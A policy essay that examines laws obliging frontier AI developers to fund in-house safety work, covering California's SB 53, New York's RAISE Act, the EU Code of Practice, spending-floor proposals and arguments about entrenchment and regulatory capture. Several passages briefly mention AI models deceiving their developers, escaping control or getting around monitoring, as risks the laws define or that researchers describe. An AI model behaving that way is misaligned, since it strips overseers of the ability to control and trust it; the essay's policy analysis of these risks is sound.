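# Requiring AI companies to fund safety work in-house: the case for it and the objections about entrenchment and accountability

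## What a duty to invest in safety in-house means, and what the law already requires

A growing number of laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to do safety work on those models and pay for it. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. The dispute over these laws is largely about who decides what counts as safety work and whether a company has done enough.

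Supporters argue that competition leads companies to spend too little on safety, and that only the developers have the knowledge and access to do the work. Some critics fear entrenchment, in which a rule strengthens established companies by burdening their present or future competitors more. These critics often also suspect regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or their enforcement to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Other critics object that a company that plans, pays for and assesses its own safety work is judging itself. They want external oversight by someone the developer does not control, such as a regulator, a licensed auditor, an insurer or a public testing body. California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, another kind of external overseer. These are private bodies that government licenses or recognizes to assess whether a developer's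 safety measures are adequate.

In-house safety work is the research, testing, security and monitoring that a company's own staff do or direct to reduce the risks of its models. In dangerous-capability tests, for example, testers check whether a new model could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon or break into computer networks on its own. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model behave as its developers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Security staff guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Monitoring teams watch how customers use the model and what it does inside the company.

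Some work is harder to classify as safety work. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers protects the company's reputation at least as much as it protects the public. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can be described as either alignment research or product development. Lawmakers have to decide whether such work counts if they regulate how much companies spend on safety, but they can leave the question open if they only require companies to manage their risks.

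### Three ways to write the duty

Legislators can write the duty as a spending floor, as management-based regulation or as a performance standard. A spending floor, such as one proposed in California, requires a company to devote at least a set share of its money, computing power or staff to safety. Management-based regulation requires a company to plan and run its own risk controls but lets it choose them. A performance standard sets a result that the company must reach by whatever means it chooses.

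Tarn Labs, an invented developer, earns $3 billion a year, spends $2 billion on research and is about to release a new model.

| Duty | What Tarn Labs would have to do | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Spending floor of 10 percent of the research budget | Spend $200 million a year on safety work | Payroll, invoices and computing logs, set against the legal definition of safety work |
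| Management-based regulation | Write a plan, for instance to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and follow it | Whether the plan covers the required topics, and whether test records predate the release |
| Performance standard | Keep the model's weights secure against a hired team of attackers with a stated budget and 60 days to try | Whether the attackers got the weights |

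A company could meet the $200 million spending floor by relabelling, which means reporting existing or unrelated spending under the heading that a rule rewards or requires. Suppose Tarn Labs spends $170 million on work that everyone would call safety and $30 million on a group that trains the model to follow instructions. If that group counts as safety, the company meets the floor without starting a new project. Accountants can audit the total, which makes the floor look the easiest requirement to enforce. But even honest accounts would show only that the money was spent, and an inspector would still have to ask what it paid for.

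Under management-based regulation, an inspector can catch Tarn Labs releasing a model before running the test it promised. The inspector can question whether that test was good enough only if the law also gives someone the power to judge the plan's adequacy. Without that power, the state can only enforce the standard the company sets for itself.

A performance standard takes the decision away from the company, but someone has to know how to measure the result. A simulated attack is a fair but imperfect test of whether model weights can be stolen. Regulators can't wait for a mass-casualty event to learn how likely a model is to help cause one, so they would need a substitute test that tracks the real danger. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to complying with the AI Act, says that finding the most effective methods for ensuring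 safety "remains an evolving challenge". It lets companies express a risk estimate as a single word such as "moderate". It is hard to base a standard precise enough to enforce on estimates like that, which partly explains why lawmakers have mostly chosen to require plans instead.

The laws in California and New York and the EU Code do not set an amount that a company must spend on safety. But they require companies to assess risks, document what they find, secure their models and report incidents, and this work takes staff and computing power. Its cost depends heavily on what each company has promised in its own plan.

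### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made California the first state with a statute specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law, reproduced in the AGORA policy archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, and the legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

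The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover biased hiring software or chatbots that harm a single user, however serious the harm.

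Each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, setting out its own plan for assessing and responding to severe risks. The framework must cover ten topics, which do not include a safety budget or the number of safety staff. Four concern risk assessment: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow when a model reaches them, the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and the use of third parties to check the results. Three concern the organization: the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure staff carry out the plan. The other three are the use of national, international and industry standards, the updating of the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model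 gets around the company's oversight.

For each topic, the company must describe how it "approaches" the matter. The verb is weak, and the bill's history suggests that the legislature chose it knowingly. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final version alongside an earlier one, which required a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail". The earlier version also required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2030, to report on whether they had followed their protocols. The enacted law contains neither requirement. On outside checking, it requires only that companies describe how they approach third-party assessment and disclose how far third parties took part in assessing each new model.

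The act makes a large frontier developer's safety commitments enforceable by requiring it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose Tarn Labs writes that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and will hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold until two named safeguards are working. No statute required that threshold or those safeguards, but once Tarn Labs has published them, it would break the law by releasing a model over the threshold with only one safeguard working. The Attorney General may then sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organization METR, describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

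This mechanism gives a careful lawyer some reason to prefer vague promises. If Tarn Labs had promised only to "apply safeguards appropriate to the risk", the Attorney General would have found it much harder to prove a breach. The company may also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, though if the change is material it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that only just passes the $500 million threshold. The publicity of a lawsuit may well matter more than the fine.

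Other duties give the state and the public information to compare with the framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

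A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers. Large frontier developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

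Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is again narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the plain wording of the definition, Tarn Labs would not have to report a theft of its weights that had not yet hurt anyone. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also qualifies. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring qualifies even without harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

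SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's premises or records, so employees are an unusually important source of information. The act protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors and officers each quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The $1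 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the act without facing that fine.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Both laws now have the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same ten topics for the framework, and the same duty to comply with it.

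Most of the differences make New York's law stricter than California's. The bill text from the New York State Senate requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which is closer to the language that California dropped. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. A company needs the regulator's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries on internal use, while in California it only has to give notice. Penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first. However, the law firm Davis Polk notes that RAISE, unlike California's law, contains no whistleblower protections.

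New York has also created a dedicated regulatory office (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services, and the department can make rules after public notice and comment. Those rules could eventually specify some of what the statute leaves to companies. The office has already opened a registration portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act. This is in a sense a compulsory payment for safety, but it funds external oversight rather than safety work inside the company.

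Congress can override, or "preempt", both state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that threatened lawsuits against states over AI laws his administration considers excessive, as Davis Polk notes.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European rules come closest to an explicit duty to fund safety work. The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models on the EU market that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Providers can meet the act's safety obligations by following the Code of Practice, which its drafting chairs call a "voluntary tool" in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its Safety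 and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the act by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information and model access because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, at every level of the company. The Code's model arrangement puts an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring the work. Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of resources "that are appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The resources it names are people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. A separate clause covers resources for handling serious incidents. The preamble adds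 that systemic risk assessment and mitigation "merit significant investment of time and resources".

What this requires depends on the meaning of "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define it as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice is what the providers of such models accept as best. The standard for one company's effort therefore depends partly on what its rivals do, and if all of them spent too little, comparing them would not alone reveal it.

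The Code is more concrete about the teams that test models. Kodama and Chen summarize an appendix under which evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support. The recommended minimum is 20 business days of access to a model before release. For each model, the company must also report to the AI Office what resources it gave its evaluators. If Tarn Labs gave three testers four days with a new model, the Office could see this in the report and ask how they had completed the work. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provisions, and the documents it requires don't have to include the size of a company's safety team.

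Signatories also commit to develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This resembles a performance standard, except that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify, and must leave a safety margin. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that fixing the criteria in advance keeps companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. That is probably too generous, since a company may update its framework. It must log what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new text within five business days, so the Office would at least know that the criteria had changed.

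Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission enforces the AI Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has met the act's obligations. Article 101 of the act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Tarn Labs, with $3 billion in revenue, could be fined up to about $90 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But to fine a company for underfunding its safety team, the Commission would have to show that the team was inadequate for the risks of a particular model, and the Code contains no figure for judging that.

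## The case for requiring developers to pay for safety work themselves

Supporters of requiring AI companies to do safety work in-house make four arguments. Whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. A company that spends on safety when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage. Developers have the knowledge, the models and the computing power. And building safety in during training costs less than adding it afterwards. The first two arguments are reasons for the law to make companies pay, but they would justify a tax equally well. A regulator needs the last two to explain why a company can't pay a tax and leave the work to somebody else.

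### Who creates the risk

A developer collects the revenue from its models, but strangers bear much of the harm if a model helps somebody build a weapon. Courts normally correct this mismatch by making a company compensate its victims, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose Tarn Labs is worth $30 billion and runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cause $300 billion in damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, but Tarn Labs can lose only its own $30 billion, so its expected loss is $300 million. It would therefore save money by turning down a $500 million program that removed the risk.

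Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article about Anthropic's planned stock market listing, makes a similar point about limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a large enough catastrophe. The article calls for government to license developers, test models independently and have the power to halt them, which is very different from a spending floor. Its argument supports prevention at the developer's expense but leaves open who should carry out the work.

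### Why a company would not spend alone

A hypothetical game illustrates the added effect of competition. Two companies split a market worth 100. Safety work costs 10 and cuts a company's chance of causing an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. A company that does this work while its rival skips it loses 15 of the market to the rival, perhaps because it releases its models later. An accident at either company costs each company 600, since customers and governments turn against the whole industry.

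If neither company spends, each sells 50 and faces a combined accident risk of 4 percent, so it loses an average of 24 to accidents and keeps 26. If both spend, each sells 50, pays 10 for the work, loses an average of 12 to accidents and keeps 28. If only one spends, the combined risk is 3 percent and each company loses an average of 18. The spender sells 35, pays 10 for the work and keeps 7, while its rival sells 65 and keeps 47.

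| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the safety work | 28 (rival 28) | 7 (rival 47) |
| Company skips it | 47 (rival 7) | 26 (rival 26) |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns 19 more by skipping the work. It saves 10 and is better off by 15 in the market, while its own expected accident losses rise by only 6. Both companies therefore skip the work and earn 26, although both would earn 28 if both did it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law can solve it by making both companies spend, provided the expected fine for breaking it exceeds 19. If inspectors caught half the violations, the fine would have to exceed 38.

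In this game, the threat that a rival would stop spending too in later years only weakly deters a company from breaking a voluntary agreement. The company that breaks it gains 19 at once and loses only 2 a year afterwards from the agreement's collapse, so it stays ahead for nine years.

Losing customers makes the dilemma worse, but it would exist even if market shares were fixed. A company would still pay 10 for work that cut its own expected losses by only 6, while its rival got the other 6 in benefits. If customers rewarded safety, and a company could win business worth more than 4 by spending alone, it would do so without any law. Business customers do pay for reliability and data protection, which they can check to some extent. They have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, and few ways to tell which model that is.

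The companies' payoffs also exclude harm to everyone else. Suppose an accident would cost outsiders 5,000. Their expected harm is 200 when neither company spends on safety and 100 when both do, so a rule that makes both spend saves outsiders 100 and leaves each company 2 better off. A company deciding alone would have to pay 10 to prevent 62 of expected damage, only 6 of which would fall on the company itself.

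Harm to outsiders matters most when the companies have little to lose. If an accident cost each company 400 instead of 600, each would earn 34 if both skipped the safety work and 32 if both did it. The companies would share a reason to oppose the rule, although it would still save outsiders 100. Limited liability pushes real companies toward this situation.

All of this assumes that the 10 buys real safety. If it buys reports that nobody uses, and the chance of an accident stays at 2 percent, the rule only cuts each company's earnings from 26 to 16. To be worth its cost to the companies, the work must deliver at least five-sixths of the promised reduction in risk. If harm to outsiders is also counted, about a sixth is enough. A large potential catastrophe can therefore justify a rule that wastes much of the money, but not one that leaves the risk unchanged, as would happen if companies complied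 by relabelling existing work.

Politicians and companies have made the competition argument about actual laws. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presented SB 53 as a way to put companies on an equal footing by writing their voluntary commitments into law. eWeek reported in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that Anthropic supported the bill because it thought the law would keep developers accountable while they competed. In the game, a company that already meant to spend on safety would support the rule, but so would a company that expected the rule to hurt its rivals more than itself. Corporate support is therefore weak evidence for either motive.

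In September 2026, sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that third parties would verify the agreement and that it would not replace government action. Verification would help, because a company can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. But in the game, someone would still have to impose a penalty greater than 19 on the company that broke the agreement.

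### Why the work should happen inside the company

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave the standard reason for leaving risk controls to the regulated company, which is that firms know their own operations better than any inspector does. Government can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results of its actions appear. It can prescribe one technology for all firms if they are much alike, or set a performance standard if inspectors can measure the results. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer argued, requiring firms to plan works better.

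Frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Developers use different training data and safeguards, and they change both often, so a control that works on one model may do little for the next. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argued that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers. They compared management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects passers-by only while a person holds the handle. The comparison helps supporters less than it might seem to, because the leash needs a competent holder outside the company. Coglianese and Lazer had also noted that "good management" is an ambiguous standard, which involves regulators more deeply in a firm's business than other kinds of rule do.

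For now, the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks of their models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) concede that this reliance "may be disturbing". They still expect it to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, even if governments regulate robustly and independent testing expands far beyond its current capacity.

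Developers have an advantage over outsiders partly because they keep the model weights to themselves, but a legislature could require them to give qualified testers access. The knowledge that staff gain from training a model would be harder to hand over: which experiments failed, what the training data contained, and when an odd behavior first appeared. A public laboratory would also need a great deal of computing power to repeat that work. These practical barriers give supporters a good reason to put duties on developers, though they don't show that the developers should assess the results.

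Some dangerous behavior develops during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns to deceive its developer or users. A hospital or bank that buys access to the model can do little to find such a tendency, let alone remove it, and may be deceived itself. This makes the developer the right party to address the problem, but it doesn't establish that early work is cheaper.

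O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on cost in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of frontier developers. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and did far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

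The experiment supports early safety work against one hazard, in models whose weights an attacker can modify. Developers can't filter out deception in the same way, because it isn't a body of facts. They must also keep paying for safety work after release, since spending the whole budget beforehand would leave much of the danger unaddressed. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring because attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards.

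### Which companies should carry the duty

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It would cover Tarn Labs, which has a $2 billion research budget, no matter how little computing power the company used for its latest model.

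They argue partly that the computing power used in training is an increasingly poor guide to risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, did better than many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly took fewer operations to train than the usual threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers who count operations also have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the generation of artificial training data. If they regulated models based on dangerous behavior instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for it.

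Some risks don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage the systems that protect a company, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm and train its own model. A company might also own a skilled autonomous agent that has no secret information about pathogens, and a weaker model that does. Someone who combined them could do things neither model could do alone, and testing each model separately might miss this. A duty on the whole company can cover its security, its staff and the ways it combines its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to financial regulation, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a previously safe product dangerous overnight.

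A developer could try to escape the rule by splitting its research among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a crude evasion would be obvious. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, they would still regulate the largest companies, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

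The paper takes no position on what the covered companies should have to do. The options it lists range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, with written risk protocols, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions in between. It does not discuss a minimum level of safety spending, though one could be added. A company would then have two reasons to report as little AI research spending as possible. A lower total could keep it below the $1 billion threshold, and would reduce the safety spending it owed if it were still above the threshold.

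The idea of regulating by company size has since reached Congress. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would set requirements in tiers by developer size, including risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Neither description mentions a minimum safety budget. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees an emerging consensus on making companies implement and publish safety frameworks. Supporters of a spending floor are therefore asking for something most current legislation leaves out.

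### Proposals for an amount

The best-known target for safety spending is a third of AI research and development budgets. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least that share to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. In October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had issued a similar statement. Its signatories asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety, and governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion. Bengio and Andrew Yao, who both co-wrote the *Science* paper, helped convene the meeting that produced the statement.

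Tarn Labs would owe about $667 million a year on this basis. Neither text bases the figure on an estimate of how much risk the money would remove, so one third is best read as a judgment that the existing balance is badly wrong. The *Science* proposal's purpose is also broad, since "ethical use" could include work on bias or privacy that does little to prevent a catastrophe. Because both texts are requests, they don't specify what would happen to a company that spent less.

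In October 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to devote "a percentage of their research" to safety, disclose how much they invest and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. The article describes the bill as already introduced, but the headline is probably right that it was still to come. California's new legislative session did not open until December, and at a hearing in October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session" (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

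No text of Becker's bill appears to be public, and there is no sign that he has filed it, so the percentage is unknown. It is also unclear what the percentage would apply to, since "a percentage of their research" could refer to money, staff or computing power. If Tarn Labs had to assign 10 percent of its researchers to safety, it could comply while giving them almost no computing power for experiments. KALW does not specify whether the bill's verifiers would check only the spending or also what it achieved.

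### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date" over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests and had never come close to providing the promised share.

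OpenAI's promise was loosely worded. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, which would become a small share of the total as OpenAI bought more, and it set no yearly amounts. In August 2024, chief executive Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20 percent of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI could count far more work under that version than one team's research. Neither version came with accounts that an outsider could check.

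This is a single case, and the account of the refused requests comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI's board had also briefly removed Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's support, so rivalry between companies may not fully explain what happened to Sutskever's team. Still, OpenAI could apparently withhold resources it had voluntarily promised and face no formal penalty, as the competition argument would predict. A law setting a spending floor would have to specify the base, the period and which work counts, or it would penalize companies under terms as ambiguous as OpenAI's.

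The federal government still relies on a voluntary pact, signed by companies at the White House in September 2026, under which leading developers should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the pact was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

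### When a safety rule lowers safety

A legal duty can also do harm if it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for a field such as medicine. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist then adds to both and takes the product to market, and the two share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

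The harm arises because the developer acts before the specialist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rule the developer would bring the model to a safety level of 6 and the specialist would raise it to 10. The regulator now requires the specialist to reach at least 9. The developer can save money by stopping at 4, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Starting from a lower point, the specialist finds it too expensive to exceed the requirement and stops at 9, so the rule has made the product less safe.

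Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and they prove that some rule will cause it in a wide class of cases. The proof requires that costs rise with the square of investment, that both companies invest something in safety and performance without regulation, and that work on one quality does not make the other too much more expensive. Backfiring happens only when the required minimum is no higher than the safety level the market would have reached anyway. It can happen when the rule covers the specialist alone or both companies, but never when it covers only the developer. If the minimum is set too high, the companies may instead abandon the product.

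The model also provides an argument for regulation. In it, suitable minimums for both companies improve safety and leave both earning more than they would without a rule. The developer can invest more because it knows the specialist can't respond by doing less. As in the competition game, each company gains from a restriction on the other that it could not secure alone.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on frontier developers, and in this model duties placed there don't backfire. The risk of backfiring would grow if legislators removed those duties and kept only mild ones on the businesses that use the developers' AI. But the model has only one general-purpose developer, so it can't be used to tell whether a rule would stop several from racing each other. It also treats investment in safety and the safety achieved as the same quantity, so no company in it can waste the money. A spending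 floor on developers could therefore fail in a way the model leaves out, if Tarn Labs spent its $200 million and released an AI system no safer than before.

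## The case that such rules protect the largest companies

Required safety spending could make AI systems safer and still harm the public if it shields the biggest developers from competition. Customers would pay higher prices, and fewer companies would control a powerful technology. Critics describe three ways this could happen. Some duties cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Established companies may support a costly rule because it hurts their rivals more. Regulators who depend on established companies for expertise may write rules that suit those companies.

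### Duties that cost every company the same

A developer has to test whether its model can help people make biological weapons, and the tests are the same for a million users as for a billion. Its lawyers also need about as long to write a safety framework in either case. Suppose these fixed duties cost $20 million a year. They would take 4 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.04 percent from one that earns $50 billion.

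A spending floor of 10 percent of the research budget would take the same share of that budget from large and small companies. This objection is therefore stronger against the duties lawmakers have enacted, which involve a good deal of fixed work, than against the floor some supporters want. But the same share can still be harder for some companies to bear. Osier AI, an invented challenger to Tarn Labs, earns $520 million a year and spends $600 million on research, with investors covering its losses. It has almost no safety staff, while Tarn Labs already spends $170 million on safety.

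| | Tarn Labs | Osier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $2 billion | $600 million |
| Safety spending under a 10 percent floor | $200 million | $60 million |
| Current safety spending | $170 million | $5 million |
| Extra spending needed | $30 million | $55 million |
| Extra spending as a share of the research budget | 1.5 percent | 9.2 percent |

If Osier AI has $400 million in the bank and loses $300 million a year, it can last 16 months without new investment. The extra $55 million a year would shorten that to about 13 and a half months unless it cut other research. Supporters can fairly answer that Osier AI is the company that spends too little on safety, so the rule ought to affect it most. That answer is persuasive if its models are as dangerous as Tarn Labs' models. If they are much weaker, the rule makes Osier AI pay for a risk it hasn't created.

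A revenue threshold would also give companies near it good reason to turn customers away. If the floor applied only above $500 million in revenue, Osier AI's required safety spending would jump from zero to $60 million as its revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million. Legislators could remove the jump by raising the rate gradually, from zero at $500 million in revenue to 10 percent at $1 billion. At $520 million in revenue, Osier AI would then have to spend 0.4 percent of its research budget, or $2.4 million, on safety.

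A House discussion draft would create two tiers of frontier developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and those with more than $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. But the lower tier would cover smaller companies, and even a fixed spending requirement of $2 million would take 4 percent of revenue from a developer that earned $50 million.

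### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from an increase in its rivals' costs even when its own costs also rise. Suppose a rule adds 20 cents to a large developer's cost of serving a thousand requests and $1 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals raise their prices or serve fewer customers, and the market price goes up by 60 cents. The large developer now makes 40 cents more on every thousand requests. It gains overall unless the higher price drives away too many customers.

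An exemption for small companies changes the result, because exempt rivals have no added costs and so no reason to raise prices. The large developer then has to absorb most of its 20 cents. A company that wanted to use regulation against start-ups would therefore oppose exemptions or try to keep the threshold low. Under a $500 million threshold, it could still hope to burden a company like Osier AI.

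The other part of the legal threshold, computing power, may cover more companies over time. A legal summary on Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A company that develops such a model and has less than $500 million in revenue would still avoid the heaviest duties, but it would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

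### Regulators who need the industry's help

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Each company can gain a lot from a favorable rule, so companies organize and lobby, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such companies often have allies with better motives. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed.

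The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It considers many of the advocates sincere and thinks it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking regulatory capture. In its account, they draw legislators' attention to possible harms, and the companies then use their greater knowledge to shape the details. A company might, for example, help write legal definitions that shift the cost of compliance onto firms that took no part in the drafting, and future entrepreneurs can't object because they don't have companies yet.

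R Street also explains why developers would want protection. Leadership in AI has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. Companies facing that much competition may prefer a regulated market with fewer rivals. Some may instead want to head off harsher rules by helping to write milder ones. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf has also warned that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture.

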